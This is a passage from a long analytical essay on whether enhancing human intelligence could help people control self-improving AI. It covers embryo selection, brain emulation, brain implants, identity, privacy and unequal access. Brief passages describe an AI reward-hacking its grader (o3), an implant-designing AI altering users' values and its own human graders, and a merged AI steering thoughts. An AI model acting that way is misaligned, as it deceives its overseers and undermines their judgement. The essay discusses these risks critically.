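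### Whether enhanced people would stay trustworthy

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enhanced people might try to seize power. They think the problem is manageable if those people are visibly altruistic to begin with, if their intelligence rises slowly, and if they work in an institution with good incentives.

These conditions suit adults better than embryos. Nobody can tell whether an embryo will grow into an altruistic person, and a child whose parents selected for intelligence may become a musician instead of an alignment researcher, or take a job at an AI company. Benson-Tilsen also assumes that enhancement would be open to everyone, because restricting it would be unfair and probably impossible, so his method would not produce a hand-picked team. He hopes that many people will choose it and that some of their children will be wise as well as brilliant. A safety project could recruit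 those people as adults, after seeing how they behave, but it would have no control over what the others did.

Another suggestion is to improve character along with intelligence. A commenter on *new cause area human intelligence amplification* worries that enhanced people would still be tribal and biased, and proposes offering free cognitive enhancement to those who also accept moral enhancement. The commenter admits that somebody would have to decide what counts as moral improvement. Nobody has a reliable way to increase compassion, so requiring moral enhancement might also delay the plan further.

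The claim about shared motives is strongest for small changes. Einstein and von Neumann were unusual, but people could understand what they wanted. Yet von Neumann reportedly favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, so sharing human motives did not make him safe to trust with everyone's survival. A group of enhanced people could also share mistakes. Benson-Tilsen warns that they might become a close community whose members check one another less, while everyone else trusts them too much.

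### A safe AI before smarter people

The same reader who proposed moral enhancement would build a safe superintelligence first, because it could then develop enhancement much faster and more safely than people could. This plan doesn't depend on a 20-year wait, and people might never have to try crude early versions of the methods.

If people relied on a superintelligence to enhance them, the enhancement would come too late to help them make that AI safe. They would already have succeeded or failed at alignment with their present abilities. The enhancement might still greatly benefit those who received it, as a cure for a disease would. But anyone who promises that superintelligent AI will make people clever enough to control it is assuming that people can control it before they are enhanced.

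Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar point about other problems that very fast progress creates. An aligned superintelligence could solve some of them, but others will arrive before it does. People can't simply leave some solutions to it, such as agreements to share power after it arrives.

A more cautious version would use AI that is only slightly superhuman. One commenter on *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* would use such an AI to help develop whole brain emulation if the world were well coordinated. In the actual world, the commenter hopes that whoever gets such an AI first will not let it optimise itself and will give alignment researchers time to study it.

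Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI clever enough to solve alignment is already dangerous, and that nobody could check its solution. The second objection is weaker for enhancement, because biologists can test a proposed gene edit in cells and then in animals, whereas nobody has a harmless superintelligence on which to test an alignment method. Even so, animal tests mainly show whether a treatment is safe. Researchers can learn little from them about whether it would make a person more intelligent, and even less about how it would affect that person's motives.

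### Bostrom on enhancement and brain emulation

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered whether enhancement or AI should come first. He started from the principle that people should slow down technologies that increase the risk of catastrophe and speed up those that reduce it, which he called differential technological development. According to *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's arguments, cognitive enhancement could belong to either group. It is itself a path to superintelligence, which is a reason to slow it down, but it would also make people better prepared to solve the problem of controlling a superintelligence, which is a reason to speed it up.

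One argument in the reconstruction is that AI research should begin early because society will not prepare seriously until a large research effort is under way, and an effort that starts with poor technology will take longer to succeed, leaving more time to prepare. Whatever its merits in 2014, this argument is not a reason to go faster now that the large effort exists.

Whole brain emulation before AI looks safer at first, because the first superhuman minds would be copies of people. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group post on the relevant chapter, lists three possible advantages and Bostrom's doubts about each:

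- *People understand how human minds behave.* They would know less about an emulation that somebody had modified, though, and engineers might be able to design an AI to be easier to understand.
- *An emulation would inherit human values.* But a copy that was accurate enough to do useful work might not be accurate enough to keep its values. Human values aren't always good ones, either.
- *The change would be slower.* That isn't certain, and a slow change could leave several powers competing with one another.

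Research on emulation might also lead to AI that borrows parts of the brain's design without copying any particular person. That AI could arrive before the first emulation and have none of an emulation's advantages.

Developing emulation first would not remove the danger from AI either, since someone would probably build superintelligent AI later, and people would then face two dangerous transitions. Suppose going straight to AI carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe and emulation carries a 10 percent risk. The chance of avoiding catastrophe in both transitions is 0.9 × (1 − *x*), where *x* is the later risk from AI. This exceeds the 80 percent chance from going straight to AI only if *x* is below about 11 percent, so emulations would have to cut the risk from AI nearly in half. They might do so, because there could be many of them and they could think fast enough to supervise the new AI.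 Bostrom judged that emulation would probably reduce the risk of the first transition, but that its overall effect was unclear.

According to the post, emulation looks better to someone who expects it to arrive at about the same time as AI. That timing was easier to believe in 2014. Since then, researchers have mapped the wiring of a fruit fly's brain, while AI now writes most of the code at leading laboratories. Emulation is now likely to come first only if AI development halts for a very long time.

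### Raising people and AI in step

Cortese (2014), in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, proposes a way to avoid putting either first. He treats intelligence as the capacity to bring about changes in the world, and thinks the danger comes from one agent having far more of it than the others. If everyone became more intelligent at about the same rate, no one would be superintelligent compared with anyone else. He therefore wants a self-improving AI to raise people to its next level before each upgrade. In outline, one cycle would go like this:

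1. The AI chooses the level of intelligence it will reach next, but does not upgrade itself yet.
2. It develops a test, comparable to the Turing test, for whether people are about as intelligent as that.
3. It works out how to change human brains enough for people to reach that level, using biotechnology, implants or very small machines, and people receive the treatment.
4. Once people pass the test, the AI upgrades itself and begins the next cycle.

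The first difficulty is that the AI writes the test, so it could set an easy one or train people to pass without making them more capable in general. An independent examiner would have to understand the AI's abilities very well. There may also be no single level of ability to compare. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code but is much weaker at choosing what to research, so people are behind it in one respect and ahead in another. Even if an enhanced person were as intelligent as the AI, people wouldn't have equal control, because a company can run a million copies of the AI but can't copy the person.

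Cortese wants the AI to wait for people because it regards their enhancement as a necessary step towards its own improvement. Cortese thinks this avoids the need for goals that stay fixed through every upgrade. But an AI can rewrite its software without enhancing people, so one that cared only about improving itself would do better to skip that step. To prevent this, developers would have to give the AI a commitment to waiting for people that survives every upgrade, which is the kind of fixed goal Cortese hoped to do without.

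Cortese recognizes that if people and AI were enhanced together, people would improve more slowly. An AI can change itself by editing files, but changing a brain requires finding out which alteration would help and then inventing a way to make it in living tissue. He adds that a person whose brain changed too much at once might no longer feel continuous with their past self, a concern an AI might not share. Suppose the AI could upgrade itself every six months, while each new brain treatment needed seven years of trials. The AI could complete ten upgrades in 5 years on its own, but would need 70 if each had to wait for a new brain treatment. Cortese proposes gradually replacing the brain with a simulation, so that people become software too. The plan would then depend on a technology much harder to develop than the first few treatments, and on whether the person survives the replacement.

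Because of this delay, a rival not bound by the rule could finish its tenth upgrade while the cautious developer was still waiting for its first trial. Cortese discusses treating self-improving AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction under international law. He doubts that law alone would be enough, since a developer who successfully broke it might become too powerful to punish. He suggests combining the law with a limited AI that watches for violations. The in-step plan therefore needs much the same worldwide enforcement as the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want.

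The idea works better if people decide when the AI is upgraded. They could control the chips and refuse to install each upgrade until independent tests showed that enough people had caught up. The people judging the AI would then always be about as capable as it is, which would answer the worry about people approving work they no longer understand. This would require every developer to observe a series of long pauses.

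Researchers have recently proposed a milder form of cooperation called "co-improvement", which Jack Clark of Anthropic describes in his newsletter. People and AI would choose problems, design experiments and develop safety methods together, with the aim of making both more intelligent. People would gain by learning from the research, without any change to their brains. The proposal closely resembles Engelbart's loop of 1962. It could keep people involved in each cycle, but it would not force the AI to stop if they fell behind.

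### Whether people could wrong a self-improving AI

Cortese has a moral objection to fixing an AI's values as well as a practical one. He holds that any intelligent agent able to modify itself longs to determine its own life, so tying it to values someone else chose would wrong it, as it would wrong a person. He thinks this is even worse when the values belong to the less intelligent beings the AI was built to surpass. He also objects on behalf of people, who would lose control over their own lives if a single AI decided humanity's future.

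Cortese's argument about the AI depends on the AI having interests of its own. Changing a thermostat's setting does not wrong the thermostat, because nothing is better or worse for it. Cortese infers that an AI able to modify itself longs for freedom, but a system can have that ability without longing for anything. An AI might be able to rewrite its own code without having any experiences, and there is no agreed test for whether a system has them.

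Even if the AI does have interests, it might not want to choose its own values, since a system that cares about a goal has reason to protect that goal from change. Its makers also couldn't leave the choice entirely to the AI, because it would need some values to choose others. If developers don't select the first ones deliberately, those values will come from the training data and chance. The philosopher Steve Petersen argued in 2007 that it can be permissible to build robots that sincerely want to serve people, since serving would fulfil the robots' own desires. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza disagreed in 2020, arguing that if people make an AI that deserves the same moral consideration as a human, they should design it with self-respect and the freedom to explore other values. Similarly, parents can give a child its first values without wronging it, as long as they leave it able to question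 them.

Cortese's own plan would fail his standard. If the AI must enhance people before it may improve itself, its designers have imposed a goal that holds it back for the sake of others. He could reply that some limits are fair when one agent endangers the rest, as laws are among people, but that would also justify giving the AI values that keep people safe.

The possibility that AI has interests matters for how fast it should improve itself, as well as for alignment. Fast cycles of self-improvement would create and replace many systems whose moral status was unsettled. One cheap precaution is to keep retired models. Anthropic committed in November 2025 to preserving the files that make up its publicly released models after it retires them, so that it could run them again. Slower development would also give researchers time to study whether the systems can suffer. An uncertain duty to AI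 may therefore justify choosing the restraints on self-improvement carefully, but it is a poor reason to remove them.

### Joining people to AI

Sam Altman argued in a 2017 blog post that merging with AI was probably the best outcome people could hope for. He expected people and superhuman AI to come into conflict if they were separate species that both wanted to be dominant, so he wanted them on the same team. His idea of a merge was broad enough to include a close friendship with a chatbot, while Elon Musk had a physical connection in mind. When Neuralink presented its device in 2019, Musk said that even a benign AI would leave people behind, and that a fast link to the brain would give them the option of merging with it. He has often complained that people take in information quickly through their eyes but can only express it slowly, by speaking or typing.

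A faster link between brain and computer would help where slow communication limits a person's control over an AI. Someone who noticed an AI deleting the wrong files could stop it a second sooner. The AI might also learn more about what a person wants from brain signals than from typed instructions, which could help with alignment. But a passing impulse is a poor guide to what the person would choose after thinking about it.

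But control also requires judgement. An implant that delivered a thousand-page plan in a second would not let its user understand the plan that quickly, or see a flaw that only a better reasoner could find. If the dog in Conitzer's comparison had a perfect link to its owner's brain, the owner would know sooner when the dog wanted a walk, but the dog still could not help decide whether to move to Japan.

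Chess gives some evidence of what happens as the machine improves. In 1998 Kasparov played a public match in which both players could consult computers, and in 2005 two amateurs using three ordinary computers won a tournament open to any combination of people and machines. For a while, people who knew when to overrule a program could improve on its play. Programs are now so strong that overruling one usually makes the move worse. Players can still choose the move, but doing so no longer improves the result, and a faster way to enter moves would not change that.

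Supporters can reply that a future device would not just pass messages but add reasoning ability to the brain, until the person and the AI thought as one. But if the AI did most of the reasoning, the person would depend on its being aligned. A misaligned AI could influence the person's thoughts from the inside, which would be harder to notice than bad advice on a screen. People would have to solve alignment before they could safely connect such a system to a brain, so merging with it would not let them avoid the problem.

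## What enhancement designed by AI could do to a person's identity, values and privacy

An enhancement could make someone more intelligent but still harm them by changing what they love or letting other people read and steer their thoughts. Philosophers began to argue about such changes when genetic engineering was the main prospect, and most assumed that humans would design the enhancements. Having an AI design them weakens some of those arguments and strengthens others.

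### Gifts and designs

In *The Case Against Perfection*, the philosopher Michael Sandel (2004) objects to the attitude behind enhancement, which he sees as a drive to master nature, including human nature. He argues that people who see talents as gifts accept that much of life is outside their control. He thinks parenthood teaches people to accept what they did not ask for, because parents love children whose traits they did not pick. Sandel rejects two familiar objections to enhancement. He says it need not make sport unfair, because some athletes have always had better genes than others, and it does not rob children of a choice, because nobody chooses their own genes.

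Sandel also predicts that if people could choose their talents, others would blame them for lacking any. A coach might fault a basketball player for being too short, for example. He expects successful people to feel less obliged to share with the unlucky, because they would regard their abilities as achievements. The second prediction is doubtful when parents pay for a child's talent, since that child has earned it no more than one who was born with it.

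Kahane (2011), in *Mastery Without Mystery*, replies that Sandel confuses mastery with wilfulness. Parents who choose an embryo for the child's wellbeing are following a standard they did not invent. Kahane adds that people who would forbid enhancement to keep life unpredictable are themselves trying to control the future. Douglas observes in *Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* that Sandel doesn't weigh his objection against the benefits. A reader can share Sandel's unease and still think a large enough benefit outweighs it.

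Kahane also distinguishes what nobody chose from what was not up to a particular person. If a superintelligence redesigned someone's mind, the result might surprise that person, but it would not be an accident of nature. The person would have too little control rather than too much, which is closer to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's concern.

Habermas (2003), in *The Future of Human Nature*, compares genetic design with upbringing. Parents who push their daughter towards music have to talk to her, so she can argue back, and as an adult she can reconsider what they taught her. If they instead chose her genes for musical talent, she could not argue back or undo the choice. She might welcome the talent, but her parents could not know that in advance. If she didn't, Habermas thinks she might no longer see herself as the undivided author of her own life. He also considers the relationship permanently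 unequal, because she can never choose her parents' genes in return. He makes an exception for genetic changes that prevent extreme suffering, because almost anyone would consent to them.

Many critics accuse Habermas of assuming that genes fix a person's future. Wienmeister (2022) argues in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas* that this misreads him. Pugh (2014) agrees in *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom* that many liberal objections miss Habermas's point, but thinks supporters of enhancement can still answer it. One possible answer is that a better memory gives a child more ways of life to choose from. Another is that upbringing can be irreversible too, since nobody can change their first language. These answers work less well for traits such as ambition or obedience, which push a person towards a particular kind of life.

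### Changes that alter what a person values

Adults can consent to their own enhancement, but it may change the reasons they had for wanting it. The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts enhancement up to roughly the best that humans can now do, but rejects anything far beyond that, such as an intellect far greater than Einstein's. In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) thinks Agar's case depends mostly on the idea of transformative change, which alters how people evaluate their own experiences. A man might seek a far greater intellect so that he can help his friends, then find their company as dull as a toddler's. He might be glad he did it, but only because his values had changed. Agar also expects people who no longer age to fear death so much that the fear restricts their lives, which would reduce the benefit of living for 1,400 years.

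Blackford replies that people already make transformative choices when they have children or join the army, and that most people's values include some openness to change. But someone thinking of having a child can watch other parents, while nobody has yet met a radically enhanced person. Blackford therefore recommends moderate steps, with time to assess the results of each. This requires some people to live with a change long enough for others to learn from them. If an AI produced a better design every few months, each new group of users would be the first to try its design.

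The *reversal test*, which Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord published in 2006, can be used to challenge Agar's preference for staying near present limits. Someone who thinks it would be bad to raise human intelligence must also consider whether it would be good to lower it. Hardly anyone thinks it would, so the person should explain why the present level, which evolution produced without aiming at anyone's happiness, happens to be best. If they can't, they may simply be favouring what already exists.

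In Bostrom and Ord's example, a poison that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and slightly damages everyone's brain. People take a safe gene therapy that permanently raises their intelligence just enough to cancel the damage. Years later, the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than people were before the poisoning. Someone who had objected to raising intelligence, but would not add more poison to prevent this, seems to accept that higher intelligence would be better and that their objection was to the change itself.

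The test doesn't show that anyone should accept a particular enhancement. Suppose a treatment has a 90 percent chance of giving someone the equivalent of 2 extra good years of life and a 10 percent chance of causing brain damage equivalent to losing 30. The expected gain is 1.8 years and the expected loss is 3, so they should refuse even if they would love to be more intelligent. Adopting an enhancement also causes disruption, such as the need to redesign schools and jobs, and Bostrom and Ord accept that disruption and risks of this kind can justify keeping things as they are.

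The test works even less well for values. Someone who cares equally about honesty and kindness would object to a shift toward either, because they would judge it by their present balance. People have to use some values to judge a change, and their present ones are the only ones they have, so this isn't bias.

### Whether the same person survives

A person might also not survive having parts of their brain replaced. In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider discusses people who gradually replace their brain tissue with chips. Many enthusiasts believe that a person is a pattern of information and survives as long as the pattern does. Schneider objects that a pattern can be copied. If a company made two copies of a woman's mind, the copies could lead separate lives, so they could not both be her, and nothing in the pattern shows which one is. Enhancement also changes the pattern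 on purpose, so enthusiasts need to say how much change a person can survive. And nobody knows whether chips can support conscious experience, so someone who replaced most of their brain might die in the process even if the resulting system said it was fine.

Chalmers gives one of the best replies. He imagines replacing 1 percent of a brain each month with circuits that work in exactly the same way. It seems absurd that the person would die in any particular month, so they should still be alive after a hundred months. Critics can answer that many small steps sometimes add up to a large loss, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time. Chalmers's argument also supports copying a brain better than it supports enhancing one, because his circuits do exactly what the old neurons did, and a chip that enhanced someone would not.

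Derek Parfit thought that what matters is the continuation of memories, intentions and character, not survival in the strict sense. This continuation can be more or less complete. On that view, someone considering an implant should worry less about whether they will still be the same person afterwards and more about how much of what they care about will last.

### Making people cleverer without making them better

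Some philosophers want to use enhancement to change people's values. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that it is easier to cause great harm than to prevent it or do as much good. A driver can kill several pedestrians in seconds, but rarely gets the chance to save that many. Cognitive enhancement would speed up science and give more people the knowledge to make a weapon such as an engineered plague, and only one of them would have to use it.

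The risk grows quickly with the number of people who have such knowledge. If each of them independently had a one-in-a-million chance per year of using it in an attack, the yearly chance of an attack would be about 10 percent with 100,000 such people and about 63 percent with a million. Bringing it back to 10 percent would require each person to become ten times less likely to attack. Persson and Savulescu therefore want moral enhancement, such as a stronger sense of fairness and more concern for strangers, to come before or alongside cognitive enhancement.

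Benson-Tilsen also thinks that helping takes more understanding than harming, but he concludes that extra intelligence mostly benefits people who want to help. His conclusion fits harms that almost anyone can already cause, such as a stabbing, while Persson and Savulescu's conclusion fits weapons that only a few experts can make today.

The philosopher John Harris objects that goodness has little worth in people who cannot do wrong. He calls the ability to do wrong the "freedom to fall", after a line in Milton's *Paradise Lost*. He also argues that acting well takes reasoning as well as kind feelings. A judge who felt more sympathy for the defendant in front of her might neglect victims who were not in the room. Harris therefore expects education and clearer thinking to improve people's morals more than a drug that changed their emotions, and he thinks cognitive enhancement would help.

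Persson and Savulescu answer that a person with a strong conscience is no less free than anyone else. The freedom to murder also seems a small thing to lose compared with the victim's life. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* suggests that Michael Hauskeller's version of the objection is harder to answer this way. He argues that whoever engineers other people's feelings gains control over those people. Parents and teachers shape children's feelings too, but Habermas would say that they give reasons, which a child can later reject.

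People also disagree about what to enhance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) explains that a follower of Kant would want people to become better at examining their motives, while a follower of Hume might want them to have more empathy. It adds that the same change can help in one situation and harm in another, since lying is sometimes right. Anyone who asked an AI to make people more moral would have to settle these disagreements first or let the AI settle them.

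### An implant that changes what its user cares about

People might not understand how an enhancement designed by AI worked. That alone need not rule it out. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without fully knowing how they work, and patients consent on the basis of the known effects. An enhancement's effects on a person's values are harder to establish, because researchers learn about them largely by asking the person treated, and the treatment may have changed how that person answers.

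Implants can already alter preferences without anyone intending it. In 2014, Mariska Mantione and colleagues described a man with electrodes implanted deep in his brain to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. He developed a passion for Johnny Cash, whose music had never interested him much. When the implant's battery ran down, he went back to his old favourites. This change was harmless, but an implant could also alter a preference that matters more to the person.

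Suppose an accountant gets an implant to help her concentrate. An AI designed it by trying many patterns of stimulation on earlier users and keeping those that made people work longest without distraction and report the most satisfaction a year later. A pattern could achieve this by strengthening attention or by making users care less about everything except work, and the best-scoring pattern does some of both.

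Before the operation, the accountant gives her relationships 60 percent of the weight and her work 40 percent when she judges how her life is going. Afterwards, she gives relationships 20 percent and work 80 percent. On a ten-point scale, her work improves from 5 to 8 and her relationships decline from 7 to 4. Her life as a whole scores as follows:

| | Life before the implant | Life with the implant |
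|---|---|---|
| Judged by her old values | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Judged by her new values | 5.4 | 7.2 |

The implant made her life worse by her old values but much better by her new ones, so she will sincerely tell the researchers that she is delighted. With a thousand users like her, the trial would look like a great success. She is clearly still the same woman, so Schneider's worry doesn't arise. But if she used to think of herself as a sister and friend first and an accountant second, the implant has changed the description under which she values herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia, following the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, calls this her practical identity.

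An implant that changes a person's values can't be judged by her new values alone, because then any implant that made people adore their implants would be justified. Her old values aren't enough either, since by that standard a man could never benefit from losing a hatred he approved of. Blackford thinks people may have to choose by their present values, which can include a wish to change. A reasonable minimum would be for the user to approve of the likely shift beforehand and of the result afterwards. The accountant's implant fails this test because nobody told her about the shift, and perhaps nobody knew.

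The AI in this example could change people's values without a hidden plan, because its training rewarded satisfaction and changing what people want is one way to make them satisfied. The late version of OpenAI's o3 did what it expected its grader to reward. An AI that designs implants could also change its graders, because they are the people whose brains it alters. If those people then supervised the next AI, they would judge it by their altered values and might approve of the same flaw that led the first AI to alter them.

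Precautions could include leaving some people unenhanced, using several independent designs, and asking users' families and friends what has changed. Another could be to switch the device off before asking the user. In 2004, Dutch doctors reported on a man with Parkinson's disease whose brain stimulator let him move but made him manic. They turned it off and asked him to decide while he was thinking clearly. He chose to live in a psychiatric hospital with the device on rather than be bedridden with it off.

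This works only if switching the device off restores the earlier state of mind. After years with an implant, the brain may have adapted to it, and nobody can switch off an edited gene in a neuron. The accountant could state beforehand how much change she would accept, but if she later wanted to keep the implant, removing it would override the wishes of a competent adult. Starting with weak stimulation and reviewing her case before each increase, while her old values still had some influence, would be better.

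### Who can read and change the device

An implant that adjusts itself to its user has to record brain activity, and AI keeps getting better at interpreting these recordings. In 2023, Jerry Tang and colleagues used a brain scanner and a language model to recover the gist of stories that people were hearing or imagining. They needed about 16 hours of recordings from each person, and people could spoil the results by thinking about something else. In 2025, Erin Kunz and colleagues decoded silent inner speech from electrodes in the brains of people with paralysis. Their system could also detect some numbers that participants counted in their heads and did not mean to communicate. The researchers tested a safeguard in which the decoder started only after the user thought of a password, which it recognised more than 98 percent of the time.

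Erler and Müller doubt that all brain monitoring violates mental privacy. A teacher may notice that a pupil isn't paying attention, so a headset that measures attention need not reveal anything private. They think reading particular thoughts would be far more serious. But in ten years, a better AI may be able to extract much more from a recording that shows only attention today. Someone who agrees to let a company keep the recording can't know what it will reveal, so deleting it would protect them better than a promise about how the company will use it.

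Users also depend on whoever maintains the device. Rita Leggett, an Australian with epilepsy, had an implant that warned her of seizures, and she felt that she and the device had become one. When the manufacturer, NeuroVista, ran out of money, she and her husband tried to buy the implant, but she had to have it removed. Leggett's implant only gave warnings, but the accountant could lose both her concentration and some of her present values if her supplier closed.

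Updates cause a similar problem, because a new version of the software could shift her values again. Erler and Müller cite surveys in which more than 90 percent of internet users accepted terms of service without reading them, which would be a poor way to consent to a change of character. Refusing updates is also risky, because an old version may have security flaws. Erler and Müller warn that hackers could steal brain data, take over a machine that the implant controls or, if the implant also stimulates the brain, interfere with the user's thinking. Suppliers could reduce the problem by separating security fixes from changes to the stimulation and asking for consent to each such change.

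Employers may pressure people to accept such devices. Erler and Müller do not think it is obviously wrong to require a headset that monitors attention, since employers already require training. But they point out that workers may find the surveillance oppressive, that some people work well while distracted, and that a wandering mind can help creative thinking. They consider compulsory implants a more realistic danger in the armed forces, where people have to obey orders.

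Civilians may feel pressure to accept enhancement even if nobody orders them to. Sandel reports that players on some sports teams face criticism for "playing naked" if they don't take stimulants. An accountant whose colleagues all had implants might miss every promotion if she refused one, and someone who couldn't afford one wouldn't have that choice. She could take off a headset at the end of the day, but an implant that made work matter more to her would also affect her evenings with her family. Her employer would benefit from this change in her values, which she might regret. Even if the employer pays for the implant, she should be able to refuse it without losing her job, and she and her doctor should control its settings.

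## Who would gain from enhancement and who would fall behind

The fifth premise includes the claim that people would share the benefits of self-improving AI fairly. The benefits of enhancement are hard to share fairly because one person's gain may come partly at other people's expense. For example, if an accountant gets an implant to keep up with colleagues who already have one, they lose part of the advantage they paid for.

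### When one person's gain is another's loss

Extra height helps a basketball player only while the other players are shorter. If they all grew by ten centimetres, nobody would gain an advantage. Height in basketball is a *positional good*, meaning its value to a person depends on others having less of it. Resistance to malaria, by contrast, still helps a person just as much when their neighbours have it too, and the neighbours may then pass on fewer infections.

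Intelligence can benefit people both directly and by helping them compete with others. In a hypothetical example, an enhancement lowers its user's wellbeing by 5 points through expense, time and medical risk, and directly raises it by 3, perhaps because the user enjoys understanding more. In competition for jobs and status, someone who is enhanced when nobody else is gains 4 points, and someone who is unenhanced when everybody else is enhanced loses 4. If a share *a* of the population is enhanced, each enhanced person gains 4 × (1 − *a*) from the competition and each unenhanced person loses 4 × *a*.

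Suppose an enhancement gives a person 3 points of benefit in itself and 4 more by raising their standing relative to others, but they give up 5 points to get it. Each person is then 2 points better off getting it, whatever other people do, so everyone has a reason to get it. But if everyone does, nobody is above the average, and each person has given up 5 points for a benefit of 3. They all end up 2 points worse off than if nobody had got it.

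Now suppose enhanced people also make discoveries that help everyone. The discoveries add 3 points for each person if everyone is enhanced, and proportionately less if only some people are.

| Share of people enhanced | Enhanced person, no discoveries | Unenhanced person, no discoveries | Enhanced person, with discoveries | Unenhanced person, with discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
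| Half | 0 | −2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Almost everybody | −2 | −4 | 1 | −1 |

With the discoveries, enhancing everyone leaves each person 1 point better off. People who stay unenhanced still lose, because they gain only 3 points from the discoveries for every 4 they lose to the competition. Enhancing everyone is worthwhile only if the shared benefit exceeds 2 points, and the unenhanced gain only if it exceeds 4. An enhancement with a shared benefit between 2 and 4 points would be good for a society that gave it to everyone but bad for the poor in a society that sold it.

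### How much of intelligence is positional

Sellers sometimes advertise the advantage that enhancement would give a child over others. Steve Hsu, co-founder of the embryo-screening company Genomic Prediction, has said that people would be interested in a test that tripled a child's chance of getting into the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*. The university has limited places, so if every applicant's parents had used the test, nobody's chances would have improved. Fechtel (2026) argues in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* that such companies pressure parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life.

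Wages are one measure of the private return to ability. In 2015, the economist Eric Hanushek and colleagues compared adults' number skills with their pay in 22 countries. Adults who scored one standard deviation higher earned 18 percent more on average, and 28 percent more in the United States. These figures can't separate the extra pay that comes from producing more from the extra pay that comes from beating other people to good jobs.

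Comparing countries helps to show whether higher ability makes a whole population richer or only decides who gets the best jobs. If it only decided who got the best jobs, countries with higher average scores would be no richer than others. In 2012, Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann found that countries whose school test scores were one standard deviation higher had grown about 2 percentage points faster a year over several decades. At that rate, average income would be 18 percent higher within nine years than it would otherwise have been, and the gap would keep growing. Taken at face value, this means a population gains much more from higher ability than wage differences between individuals suggest. But growing economies can also afford better schools, and good government may raise both scores and incomes, so the true effect is probably smaller.

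Inventions are another reason to expect shared benefits. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept about 2 percent of the value their innovations created, and that most of the rest went to consumers. An enhanced biologist might therefore help millions of strangers, while two enhanced lawyers on opposite sides of a case would mostly cancel out each other's advantage. The shared benefit seems substantial, but its size depends on what work enhanced people choose, and none of this evidence shows that it would make up for what unenhanced people lost.

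### Equal standing and the spread of new abilities

Even an enhancement that made everyone richer could damage people's standing as equals. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama made this concern central to his case against enhancement in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002). He argued that people have equal rights because they share an essential human quality, which he called Factor X and did not equate with intelligence or any other single trait. He feared that people who redesigned their own nature might claim more rights than those who had not.

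The philosopher Allen Buchanan replies that moral status works like a threshold. Anyone who can act for reasons and answer for their actions has full rights, and greater ability doesn't add to them, just as a physicist has no better claim to a fair trial than a plumber. Even if he is right, enhanced people might not respect those rights. Claims about ability have been a pretext for denying rights before. Until the 1960s, officials in the southern United States used literacy tests to stop Black citizens from voting.

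The danger depends on the size of the gap. Siblings already differ by about 12 IQ points on average, more than the 7-point gain Herasight claims from choosing the best of ten embryos. Fukuyama's fear applies better to repeated embryo selection or AI-designed brain treatments, which might take some people well beyond the present human range.

Buchanan also expects many enhancements to spread. In *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), he counts literacy and computers as enhancements in a broad sense, and his other examples include mobile phones. A phone becomes more useful as more people own one, so early owners benefited when others got phones. Governments benefit from teaching people to read because literate workers produce more and pay more tax. But these technologies spread at very different speeds. Around 1820, only about one adult in eight worldwide could read. Raising that to nearly nine in ten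 took public schooling and most of two centuries.

Gordon and Seth (2024), in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, doubt that implants would spread as phones did, and point out that not everyone has a laptop. The first users might earn more because of their implants, buy better ones with the money, and extend their lead before cheap versions arrived. Whether the gap keeps growing depends on how much each round of enhancement adds. If a 10 percent lead in income paid for an enhancement that added 5 points, and each later round added half as much as the one before, the lead would level off at 20 percent. If each round added as much as the last, the lead would grow without limit. Gordon and Seth also suggest that cheap implants might lead their users to think alike, while rich people bought custom-made ones that did not have this effect.

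Benson-Tilsen considers narrow access dangerous as well as unfair. Societies usually restrain people who break widely shared moral rules, such as those who would build dangerous AI against most people's wishes. If only a few people had a powerful enhancement, they could use it to escape that restraint, or having that power might lead them to start breaking the rules. Wide access would strengthen the majority who enforce the rules. This argument is good where enforcement depends on understanding and organisation, as in auditing a company, but weaker for Persson and Savulescu's engineered plagues, which a cleverer majority might not stop in time. Even if an enhancement eventually reached everyone, only a few people would have it at first.

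### What embryo screening and implants cost

Embryo screening already costs up to $50,000, plus thousands more for IVF, according to NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026). The most detailed price guide is *The practical guide to superbabies*, whose author works for Herasight, an embryo-screening company.

| Service | Price | Includes an IQ prediction |
|---|---|---|
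| One round of IVF | $14,000 to $40,000 | – |
| Orchid, ten embryos | $25,000 | No |
| Herasight, health only, ten embryos | $20,000 | No |
| Herasight, standard | $50,000 | Yes |

The Orchid figure uses the price of $2,500 per embryo that Orchid lists on its website. Most couples need two to four rounds of IVF to get enough embryos to choose from, so the guide expects most people to pay $55,000 to $150,000 in all. Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, does not cover IVF, as Live Science (2026) points out. Most of the parents are Silicon Valley executives, investors and entrepreneurs, according to City News Service's *Super babies?*

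Parents who buy these genetic scores may get very little for their money. Susan Klugman, a former president of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, told NPR that current evidence does not support the scores' accuracy, especially for complicated traits like IQ. The companies selling them say they have carefully validated their estimates. Researchers built the predictors mostly from the DNA of people of European descent, so the scores work less well for everyone else, however much they pay.

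Even if the predictions are right, embryo selection makes most financial sense for families who are already well off. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports Herasight's estimate that choosing among five embryos adds six IQ points. By Hanushek's American figure, that would go with about 11 percent higher pay. For a child who would otherwise earn $50,000 a year from age 22 to 62, the extra pay is worth about $66,000 at birth, discounted at 3 percent a year, which is less than the $78,000 cost of Herasight's standard test and two of the cheapest rounds of IVF. For a child who would otherwise earn $200,000 a year, it is worth about $265,000.

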